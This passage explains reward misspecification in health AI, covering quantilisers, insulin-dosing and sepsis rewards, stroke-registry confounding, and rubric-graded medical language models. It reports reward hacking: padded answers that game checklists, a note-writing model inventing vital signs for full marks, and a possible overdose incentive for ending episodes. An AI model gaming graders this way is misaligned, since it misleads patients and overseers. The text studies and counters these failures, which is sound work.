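No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the base policy does something disastrous one time in 10,000 and q is 0.1, the quantiliser does it at most one time in 1,000. This holds even if the designer doesn't know what the disaster might be. A learner that always takes the highest-scoring action could choose the disaster every time.

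In the earlier example of picking brushing prompts by noisy test results, choosing at random from the top 10% adds about 9 seconds when the errors have heavy tails, far more than picking the best-scoring of a million prompts. When the errors are normal, it adds about 12 seconds, roughly half as much as picking the best-scoring of a thousand. The earlier cap on measured effects, with a random choice among the tied prompts, was also a kind of quantiliser.

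The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If doctors make a fatal mistake with one patient in 1,000, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could raise that to one in 100. The bound also weakens quickly over repeated decisions. With q = 0.5 at each step, a harmful sequence of ten actions could become about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as likely. To avoid this, the program would have to rank whole sequences, which is much harder.

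### What designers need to know

| Method | What designers must know in advance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | How much benefit would justify each harm | The learner accepts too much harm or avoids useful actions |
| Constraint | How much average harm is acceptable, and how to measure it | The harm falls on a few people |
| Exclusion | Which actions to forbid, and for whom | The record is incomplete, or a patient is an exception |
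| Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation | A sensible baseline and a weight for the penalty | The learner does nothing or undoes its own good work |
| KL penalty | A trusted starting policy and the right strength | Rare errors or small changes add up |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | A trusted policy, the proxy's correlation with the true reward, and where the new policy leads | The penalty is too weak, or it blocks most of the gain |
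| Worst-case training | The same | A wrong correlation or poor training makes the policy worse than the trusted one |
| Discounting for uncertainty | That disagreement reveals errors | Models or raters share a mistake |
| Quantiliser | A base policy whose harm is tolerable even when multiplied by 1/q | Harm builds up over many decisions |

Health programs often have a good source for the second, third and fifth rows. Drug labels and clinical guidelines list actions to forbid, trials report rates of common side effects, and ordinary care can serve as the trusted policy. Designers can combine these methods, because an exclusion doesn't interfere with a limit on average harm or with a penalty for moving too far from the trusted policy. The correlation between a proxy and a true health outcome is much harder to obtain, because someone has to measure the outcome first.

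A fixed penalty still makes sense for mild harm that designers are willing to trade against benefit, such as slight annoyance. Even then, designers may need to know more to set a penalty than to set a limit. For the Oralytics cost term, the team had to guess both when people tire of prompts and how many seconds of brushing to trade against that fatigue. A weekly limit on prompts would have required only the first guess, but it would also have blocked any prompt over the limit, even on an evening when that prompt would have helped a great deal.

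## What have treatment-recommending systems learned from imperfect rewards?

Programs that recommend treatments have learned to raise whatever their rewards measured, which in one simulator meant saving money on insulin while the patient's health suffered. When programs learn from old hospital records, a treatment can also seem to earn a high reward because doctors gave it to patients who would have done well anyway.

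### A reward for blood glucose

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leads to high glucose, which damages the body over years, and too much can cause a coma or death within hours. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained programs to choose an insulin dose every five minutes for 30 simulated patients. Each program received the past four hours of glucose readings and doses, but not mealtimes.

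The reward was minus the Magni risk, a score of how dangerous a glucose level is. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) gives the formula as

risk(b) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²,

where b is glucose in milligrams per decilitre. (The version in Fox and colleagues' paper has a misplaced bracket and does not produce the values they state.)

| Glucose | 40 | 70 | 100 | 139 | 180 | 280 | 400 |
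|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 84 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 25 | 56 |

The formula penalises a reading of 70 as heavily as one of 280, which is twice as far from the ideal of 139, because low readings become dangerous faster.

The programs learned this preference. Their median risk score was 6.5, compared with 8.9 for the type of controller most common in commercial artificial pancreas systems, which link a glucose monitor to an insulin pump. Patients spent less time with low glucose (a median of 0.7% against 2.0%) and slightly more time with high glucose (26.2% against 24.7%). Fox and colleagues also tried rewarding time in the healthy range and closeness to a target, but the risk score led to fewer low readings.

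### Ending the episode to stop losing

Because the reward is never positive, a program might score higher by ending the simulation than by treating the patient. The simulation ended when glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000, so a fatal overdose would keep the program from losing more points. Fox and colleagues therefore subtracted 100,000 points whenever glucose crossed either limit.

Whether an overdose would improve the program's score depends on how well the program already controls the patient's risk. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a loss repeated forever adds up to 100 times its size. Suppose an untrained program keeps a patient at an average risk of 60, for an expected loss of 6,000 points. If an overdose ended the episode after two hours at an average risk of 150, the program would lose only about 3,200. A good program with an average risk of 6.5 has an expected loss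 of 650, so the same overdose would worsen its score. The penalty of 100,000 makes an overdose the worse option for both programs, since even the worst reading the simulation allows would add up to a loss of only about 40,000 if it lasted forever.

This fits what Fox and colleagues found. For programs trained from scratch on six of the simulated patients, the penalty cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2% of ten-day test runs. When they adapted a trained program to a new patient, they did not need the penalty and instead added 100 to every reward. This made the reward positive for any reading between about 36 and 573, so the program received more reward by keeping the patient alive than by letting the run end.

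However, they inferred the incentive from the sign of the reward and did not report any program overdosing a patient to escape further losses. The penalty also teaches a program to stay well away from dangerous readings, which could explain the fall in failures even if no program had overdosed a patient for that reason. The experiment therefore supports using the penalty but does not show why it worked.

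Such failures are easy to miss. The adapted programs failed in 20 of 9,000 test runs. But Fox and colleagues found no failures when they counted only the first five random seeds, even though those covered more than 12 years of simulated treatment.

Later simulators still need a penalty for ending an episode early. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same risk score with a penalty of 10,000. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty grows with the time left in the episode, because a program that stops earlier avoids more losses.

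That second design also shows how one correction can require another. It gives a small bonus for healthy glucose, but only when the patient takes no insulin, food or exercise at that step. This discourages needless treatment, but it also rewards inaction, so the designers added a penalty for doing nothing when glucose is clearly high. *GUIDE* (2026), a program that suggests everyday actions to people with diabetes, adds up six terms, for glucose, meals, insulin, sleep, stability and repeated suggestions, each with a weight that designers have to justify.

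### More capable learners and the price of insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used the same glucose simulator in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* to test whether more capable learners exploit a flawed reward more. They trained neural networks of different sizes to reduce a measure of health risk, then judged them by the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and emergency hospital visits. The larger networks reduced the risk of low glucose further but used more insulin. At 32 cents per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall.

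The larger networks did better on health, so it would be misleading to describe this as a program harming patients. They failed only because the researchers had chosen cost as the "true" reward, reasoning that a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest treatment. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that much extra insulin for each visit they prevented. A patient who would pay more than the hospital bill to avoid a frightening collapse could reasonably choose the larger networks' treatment.

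The wider experiment better supports the claim about capability. Pan and colleagues tried nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, and in five cases the true reward fell as the learner became more capable. In four of the five it fell suddenly at some network size, but in the glucose simulator it fell gradually. Most of the flawed rewards were positively correlated with the true ones, so a positive correlation did not prevent the problem. In the other four cases, greater capability did not reduce the true reward. In an aeroplane game, for example, larger networks flew better and also scored more points.

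Researchers have since reversed the two glucose rewards, training on cost and judging by health. This test is more worrying and shows greater harm. In the work on correlated proxies, a program trained on cost with no other limit did about eight times worse on the health measure than the policy it was meant to improve.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a cost reward in which one low reading carries the same penalty as 0.4 units of insulin. With a reading every five minutes, eight hours of low glucose would carry the same penalty as about 38 units, which is a day's supply for many patients. A program could therefore score higher by leaving someone with low glucose all night, if that somehow saved 40 units. Using less insulin usually leads to high glucose instead, and this reward has no penalty for that.

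*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tries to correct a cost-based reward instead of replacing it. Simulated raters compare how a patient is treated by the trained program and by a reference policy that imitates a few expert examples. A second network then learns a correction to add to the reward, mainly by lowering the reward for treatment the raters rejected. This produced better health than the other methods tested. But when the researchers trained on the corrected glucose reward for longer, patients' health eventually got worse again, which did not happen in the traffic and pandemic simulators. The simulated raters judged by the true health reward, with some random errors, so they knew much more about a patient's prospects than real raters would.

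### Survival or early signs in sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about doses. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that learned doses from the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions. It sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and chose one of five dose levels for each treatment every four hours. Its reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

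This reward is close to what patients want, but it gives the program little to learn from. Treating a patient over three days involves about 18 decisions, and a single result at the end can't show which of them mattered. The program also had 18,750 possible choices to assess (25 dose combinations for each of 750 groups), which was more than the number of patients.

Many designers therefore add earlier signals. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, describe the usual arrangement as short-term rewards based on severity scores and a long-term reward for survival or a quicker recovery. Aniruddh Raghu, Komorowski and others had used one for sepsis in 2017. After each four-hour period, their program received

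−0.025 × 1[SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate).

SOFA is a score of organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen. Higher values of both are worse. The tanh function levels off near 1 for large rises and −1 for large falls, which limits the effect of any one change. The program also received +15 if the patient left intensive care alive and −15 if not.

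These signals arrive quickly, but each can mislead. The original SOFA score counts vasopressors as a sign of organ failure. If a doctor gives a low dose of noradrenaline to a patient with low blood pressure, the score rises by two points even if the drug works, and the program's reward falls by 0.25. The formula gives much more weight to lactate. A fall of 1 millimole per litre adds 1.52 to the reward, about as much as a 12-point improvement in SOFA.

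Another flaw is that the tanh limit on lactate changes rewards a fast rise followed by a slow fall. If lactate rises by 4 in one period, the program loses 2.0. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four periods, the program gains 6.1. Lactate is back where it started, but the program has a net gain of 4.1, more than a quarter of the reward for survival. Without tanh, the gains and losses would cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. A program trained on old records can't easily cause such a cycle, but it may overvalue treatments that happened to come before slow recoveries.

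Zhao points out that any such combination of rewards contains judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. Even a simple reward for short hospital stays could lead a program to recommend sending people home too soon. For sepsis, a sensible compromise is to keep survival as the main reward and the early signals small, but the program then relies largely on the sparse survival signal again.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

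Komorowski and colleagues estimated that more patients would survive under their program's policy than under the doctors' decisions. They also reported that patients were least likely to die when their doctors' doses matched the program's recommendations.

Omer Gottesman and colleagues had warned earlier in 2018 that comparisons of this second kind can mislead. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so a policy that usually recommends small doses will differ most from the doses given to the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues showed that recommending no treatment, or recommending treatments at random, could produce the same pattern. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's advice for individual patients and questioned whether it made medical sense.

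The AI Clinician's developers had taken some precautions, such as testing the policy on records from a separate group of hospitals, and they published a fuller account of their methods in 2019. In 2022 several of them checked the program's advice for four kinds of hazardous decision. It made three kinds less often than doctors did, with no significant difference in the fourth. They then added penalties for unsafe decisions to the reward and trained a new version, which was safer and had about the same estimated performance. These results address concerns about individual recommendations well, but they are weaker evidence that patients would live longer, because they still came from old records.

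Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2025 on a program that recommends when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving noradrenaline. Its rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients in the validation records, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, those whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

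The program's advice is easier to learn and check when it covers one decision rather than 25 combinations of doses. But doctors may have withheld vasopressin for reasons they did not record, and those reasons may also have affected who survived. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the rule or to usual care could test whether the rule saves lives.

### Stroke and the credit for a good prognosis

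Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examines how patients' prognoses can distort the apparent value of a treatment policy. The study analyses 44,894 of the 129,033 patients in a South Korean stroke registry, those admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. A program chose among six treatments to prevent further clots, such as two antiplatelet drugs together or an anticoagulant with a statin.

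The main reward came three months after the stroke:

reward = −mRS/6 − 0.3 × 1[died] + 0.1 × 1[mRS ≤ 1].

The modified Rankin Scale (mRS) runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The reward is 0.1 for a full recovery, −0.5 for a score of 3, and −1.3 for death.

An invented example shows how such a reward can mislead. Suppose 500 patients have mild strokes and later score 1, while 500 have severe strokes and later score 4. Neither drug A nor drug B has any effect. Doctors give drug A to 400 of the mild patients and 100 of the severe ones, and give drug B to the rest.

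| | Average score | Average reward from −mRS/6 | Average reward after subtracting prognosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 1.6 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Drug B | 3.4 | −0.57 | 0 |
| All patients | 2.5 | −0.42 | 0 |

An analyst who ignored severity would conclude that giving everyone drug A raises the average reward by 0.15. This gain is false because it comes from the mild patients' good prospects, which have nothing to do with the drug. Subtracting each patient's expected score (1 or 4) removes it.

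Rhee applied the same idea to the registry. A model predicted each patient's mRS score from 743 facts other than treatment, and accounted for 70% of the variation in scores. The adjusted reward was −(mRS − predicted mRS)/6. The table shows the program's estimated advantage over doctors under several rewards.

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month result | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
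| With a penalty for getting worse within 72 hours | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Three-month result, adjusted for prognosis | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Result and penalty both adjusted | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| One-year result | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| One-year result, adjusted for prognosis | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

Even before adjustment, the gains were small. One point on the Rankin scale is worth 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is about 6% of a point. But a reader might have taken the result seriously because its p-value was 0.0002. It also passed a common check, the E-value, which estimates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence both treatment and outcome to explain the result away.

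The one-year comparison is more convincing than the three-month one. When Rhee adjusted the three-month reward for prognosis, the extra terms for death and good recovery were also dropped, so two things changed at once. The one-year rewards have no such terms, and the apparent gain at one year vanished after the adjustment.

The adjustment could also have removed some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it removed at most 27% of it, which would still leave only a small gain. Other analyses support this, including one that found no significant difference between treatments in how often patients had another ischaemic stroke. The finding comes from a single author at a company and from one registry of specialist hospitals, where most patients already received the recommended drugs. A program might still help in hospitals with more room for improvement.

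### A bad reward or a bad estimate?

Adjusting the reward for a patient's prognosis changes it by the same amount for every treatment, so it can't change which treatment is best for that patient. It also changes the average value of the program's policy and the doctors' policy equally, so with perfect estimates the program's advantage would be the same before and after the adjustment. The problem Rhee calls "reward-embedded confounding" is therefore not a flaw in the reward in the same sense as leaving out a patient's health.

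The change in the one-year result therefore suggests that the analysis did not fully separate the effects of treatment from those of severity. The reward made this error easier to make because most of its variation came from differences between patients that no treatment could change. Adjusting for prognosis is a useful way to detect the error, though Rhee does not present it as a way to correct it.

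A simulator makes it easier to tell a flawed reward from a flawed estimate of that reward. Researchers can run the trained policy and measure the simulated patient's health, so if the reward is high and the patient is unwell, the reward is a poor measure of health. With old records, they have to estimate how patients who received other treatments would have fared under the policy. The estimated reward can then be wrongly high even when the reward is a good measure of health.

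The method used to estimate a policy's value can matter more than the choice of reward. The simplest method uses the program's own predictions of how much reward its choices will earn. In Rhee's tests, these predictions were 5 to 131 times higher than those from fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to estimate the value of a fixed policy. A program's own predictions can be inflated because it tends to choose the treatments it overestimates most.

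Importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. If few patients match, the estimate depends on a handful of them. In the stroke registry, the effective sample size was about 94 of the 44,894 patients (0.21%). Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this problem but needs a model that can represent the policy's true value, and no statistic from the records can guarantee that it can.

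### Does the recommended treatment change?

Researchers can test how much a program's advice depends on the reward by retraining it under several rewards that clinicians would accept. Zhao argues that this test should be a main part of any study, because if small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, there is a problem in how the researchers defined the goal.

This can easily happen with blood glucose. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) uses a reward that subtracts 3 points for time below 70, 2 for time above 250 and 1 for time between 180 and 250. The table compares this reward with the Magni risk and the cost reward for three invented treatment plans. Lower numbers are better in the last three columns, and cost is in units of insulin.

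| Plan | Glucose over a day | Insulin used | Average risk | Range penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 minutes at 40, otherwise 139 | 45 | 4.2 | 0.15 | 50.8 |
| B | 4 hours 48 minutes at 200, otherwise 139 | 42 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 42 |
| C | 14 hours 24 minutes at 300, otherwise 200 | 25 | 20.8 | 1.60 | 25 |

Plan B does best on the risk score, plan A on the range penalty, and plan C on cost. A doctor would probably reject plan A because a reading of 40 is dangerous, but the range penalty is the same for 40 as for 69. The designers can see from this disagreement what they need to decide before a program gives anyone insulin, such as how much worse 40 is than 69.

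Differences like these also appear in real records. In 2024 Zhiyao Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset and found that programs ranked differently depending on the reward, other parts of the problem's definition and the evaluation method. Random recommendations sometimes scored better than trained programs.

A study should report how many patients would get a different treatment under each reward, and which patients they are, because two policies can have almost the same average reward but recommend different treatments for the sickest tenth of patients. Researchers should also train the program several times on the same reward. If the recommended treatment already differs between those runs for 12% of patients, a change of reward that raises the figure to 15% has added little.

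If versions of the program trained on different rewards recommended the same treatments, those recommendations would be less likely to depend on how the goal was defined, but they could still reflect bias in the records. For example, if the doctors in the records gave one drug mainly to healthier patients, every version might recommend that drug because the patients who took it were healthier to begin with.

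## What happens when a language model is trained on a grader of medical text?

The language model learns to write whatever the grader scores highly. In several experiments from 2026, the model learned to write longer answers that met more items on a checklist, but judges who didn't see the checklist preferred the answers it gave before training.

A grader is a second language model that scores the first one's output. Graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and the total becomes the training reward. Developers use graders because doctors can't read everything a model writes during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 answers to each of 12,519 medical questions in each of five rounds, about a million answers in total.

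### From the score to the patient

A higher score helps patients if the grader applies each criterion as a physician would, if answers that meet the criteria are ones a physician would call good, and if better answers lead people to do things that improve their health.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the first of these links by comparing graders with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, each on whether one answer met one criterion. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and is 100 if the grader and the experts always agree. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader, scored 76.3. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive one, scored 80.2. Three leading models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, which Mahmoud and colleagues place within the range of agreement between human experts. But the graded answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a model trained to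 score well with these graders.

The evidence on the second link is weaker, because the main training experiments used language models in place of physicians to judge whole answers. None of those experiments followed patients, so they did not test the third link.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well language models handle conversations about health. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025). That is about ten criteria per conversation. Some criteria earn points, such as advising the person to see a health professional. Others lose points, such as listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. A grader decides which criteria apply to the answer, and

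score = (points earned − points lost) / (all the points the answer could have earned).

Suppose the rubric for a conversation about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 6 for asking when the pain began and 4 for plain language, and subtracts 8 for recommending an unproven remedy. An answer that tells the person in plain language to call an ambulance, but also recommends the remedy, earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of the 20 available points, a score of 0.3.

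Researchers now use HealthBench for training as well as testing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 of the benchmark's conversations and tests on the other 1,000. *MetaRubric* (2026) starts with the physicians' criteria and point values, then adapts them during training. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a model graded its own answers to the easier conversations, trained on those grades, and then scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on the hard ones. A high HealthBench score is less informative after such training because the model has been trained on similar criteria.

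*RubricsTree* (2026) trains on HealthBench-Consensus, the subset of HealthBench limited to behaviours that physicians strongly agreed on, such as referring emergencies. These criteria give a clear reward, but a team that trains on them can no longer use them as an independent check of the model.

### Points for things the answer did not contain

Mahmoud and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the weaker grader and another with the stronger one. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had started to credit. They then counted the new credits that all three leading models rejected, weighting each by its points.

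When a model was trained with the weaker grader, the share of rejected credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The contrast was similar on science questions, and the same rise occurred with the weaker grader in models two and four times as large. On ordinary answers, the two graders had differed by only four points in their agreement with medical experts, which poorly predicted how much their results would differ in training.

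The wrongly credited answers fell into three groups of similar size. Some met only part of a criterion, such as giving a drug's dose but not its side effects when the criterion required both. Some omitted a required statement, which the grader inferred. Others discussed the right topic without making the required claim. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, split among the three groups in almost the same proportions.

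The two models also differed on HealthBench, which played no part in this training. The model trained with the cheap grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. Its training score kept rising after quality began to fall, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The other model reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate

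gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)],

where p is the probability the model gives to each word. The gap is usually negative, and it rises towards zero as the model becomes more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the leading models' scores, so developers could use it to decide when to stop. They would have gained little in these runs, however, because those scores fell only slightly after their peak.

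### A good grader with an incomplete checklist

A model can also earn points by actually meeting the rubric's criteria and still write worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three leading models to compare the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained on medical questions with the stronger grader, once with the rubric and once without it. Both comparisons had a majority winner on 432 questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 373 of these when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 355 when they did not.

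The judges who did not see the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubric points rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list the facts an answer should contain, but nobody can list every false or irrelevant statement it might make. After training, the model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more incorrect claims. They met 60% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 26%, but their safety rating fell slightly.

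The judges may have preferred the untrained model partly because they were instructed to rate a long list containing several errors below a short, accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but physicians might weigh completeness differently. Quality fell less on HealthBench's conversations, where the overall rating dropped from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults, but the questions also differed, so the smaller drop doesn't show that more penalties would solve the problem.

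### How a model can miss the point and still score well

A points total also lets an answer make up for a serious omission with several easy additions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this with Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on medical rubrics from a collection other than HealthBench. During training, the model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model applied both sets of criteria.

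Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both agreed criteria. One criterion required that the answer not bury its advice to seek care in a long text. A reminder to give fluids can earn as many points as a correct decision about urgent care and is much easier to write.

The researchers found they could detect this weakness before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how each edit changed the reward. They tested the usual points total, a version that grouped the same criteria and gave points only when an answer met every criterion in a group, and their own method, ProRubric. ProRubric also groups criteria, but adds to each group a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

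| Edit to the answer | Points total | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, so the usual total barely reflected the loss of the most important advice. ProRubric did better, but if the effects of two edits add up, an answer could still omit its most important advice, name one extra item and keep the same reward.

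Other stress tests check for different faults. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes benchmarks that use deceptive answers to impossible tasks, and repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a grader known biases so that they can tell when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers with both the training grader and a stronger model from another developer, then counts the criteria that only the training grader marks as met.

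Who writes the rubric matters too. *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains models to answer open-ended medical questions, cites evidence of a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics. It tries to narrow the gap by having several models write rubrics independently and looking for criteria they agree on.

### Do caps and shorter answers help?

These rewards already contain caps. Once an answer meets a criterion, repeating the same point earns no more points, and the total cannot exceed 1. But the model can still earn points by adding an easy fact that meets a different criterion. The limit on the total doesn't help much either when most answers score well below it, as they did in these experiments.

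Limiting length did not solve the problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, shortening answers by 42% barely changed their score on the agreed criteria. The answers were long because of how the model earned points, and a shorter answer can still leave out the decision that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues also limited every answer to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which still allowed plenty of padding.

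Penalising the model for moving away from its starting policy worked only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Grouping the criteria worked better, recovering about a third of the loss without changing their wording. ProRubric raised the score on the agreed criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and the score on the other criteria to 35.0. This improves on the usual total, but the untrained model scored 54.1 on the agreed criteria, partly because its answers were cautious.

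A simpler alternative was to train the model to imitate example answers, with no reward to exploit. This raised its HealthBench score by 9 points and left its score on the agreed criteria above the untrained model's, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 59.5. *Rubric Dropout* instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the list keeps changing.

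### Why experts should not check only ordinary outputs

The edits in these stress tests copied faults researchers already knew about. To find unknown faults, a developer could ask physicians to check a sample of the model's outputs, then correct the grader wherever the physicians disagree with it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows why an ordinary sample can miss the faults that matter most.

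Their example has one good output and K bad ones. The true reward h is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one. The grader's score j is 0 for the good output and γ > 0 for each bad one. The untrained model π produces a bad output with small probability ε, divided equally among the K bad outputs.

Suppose ε is 0.01, K is 10 and γ is 1. The grader's scores are wrong by only 0.02 on average, and physicians who check 100 outputs would expect to find one that is bad. With the usual KL penalty, training against a reward f produces a model π_f that gives each output x a probability proportional to π(x) × e^(βf(x)), where β is one divided by the penalty's strength. With β = 6, training on the uncorrected grader raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 80%. If physicians find nine of the ten bad outputs and developers correct their scores, the tenth still makes up 29% of the outputs after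 training.

The physicians therefore need to find all ten, which would mean checking about 2,900 ordinary outputs on average. If they checked only bad outputs, chosen at random, they would need about 29. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no method of independent sampling can reliably succeed with far fewer than K log K labels, and that ordinary sampling needs about 1/ε times as many.

### The regret bound

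A more general result covers any method of choosing outputs to label. Let ρ be the probability of choosing each output, and r the grader's score after correction. The quality of a trained model, J, is its average true reward minus its KL divergence from π divided by β. Its regret is the quality lost by training on r instead of h:

J(π_h) − J(π_r) ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r).

The variance measures how much the remaining errors differ from one output to another among the kinds of output that experts labelled. An error that is the same everywhere does no harm, like a toothbrush sensor that always reads five seconds short. C, the coverage factor, is the largest value of

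π_f(x) / ρ(x)

for any output x and any reward f that blends r and h. If a trained model would produce some output 30% of the time, but experts had only a one-in-1,000 chance of seeing it, C is at least 300. The bound then allows a large loss even if the corrected grader looks accurate on the labelled sample.

Nobody knows h in advance, so the researchers consider all rewards within a set distance of j. For each output, they find the highest probability that it could have after training on any of these rewards, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. This is the envelope distribution, and it makes the worst possible value of C as small as it can be. Before rescaling, an output with probability p under a model trained on the uncorrected grader gets

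p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−βσ)),

where σ is the largest error allowed for that output. With βσ = 3, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.95, while a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.17. Rare outputs therefore gain most. In the example with ten bad outputs, if the allowed error is as large as the real one, all 11 outputs become about equally likely and physicians would need about 32 labels.

To use the method, developers first train a model on the uncorrected grader and sample the model's outputs, keeping rare ones more often than common ones. Experts label those outputs. The developers then correct the grader and retrain the original model from the start.

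The guarantee requires the true reward and the corrected score to lie within the chosen distance of the original grader. Dandapanthula and colleagues say this assumption typically can't be verified. A developer who sets the distance too small could still miss a serious error.

### Invented vital signs

The researchers tested the method on notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of medical appointments. The grader, Qwen3-8B, gave up to two points for each of nine parts of a note, including the patient's vital signs. In one appointment, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked "completely normal". The model writing the note invented a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other values, and the grader gave the note full marks.

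GPT-5.6 Terra, in place of expert physicians, labelled eight notes from either the untrained model or the envelope, and a related model rewrote the grader's rubric in response. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B three times on each corrected grader. The table shows the results after 128 training updates.

| Notes used to correct the grader | Quality (0 to 1) | Three or more invented vital signs | Original grader's score |
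|---|---|---|---|
| None, untrained model | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Ordinary notes | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Envelope notes | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

The two corrected graders differed in quality by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). After 32 updates there was almost no difference, so a short trial could have missed the problem. The envelope mainly prevented harm, because quality was barely higher than before training.

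The rewritten rubrics suggest why. In one of the three runs, the rubric based on ordinary notes included a warning against inventing vital signs, but a note with a false claim could still get one point out of two for that part, while a note that correctly left out vital signs nobody had mentioned got zero. A model could therefore still score higher by inventing them. The rubric based on envelope notes removed this advantage by giving zero for any invented set of numbers.

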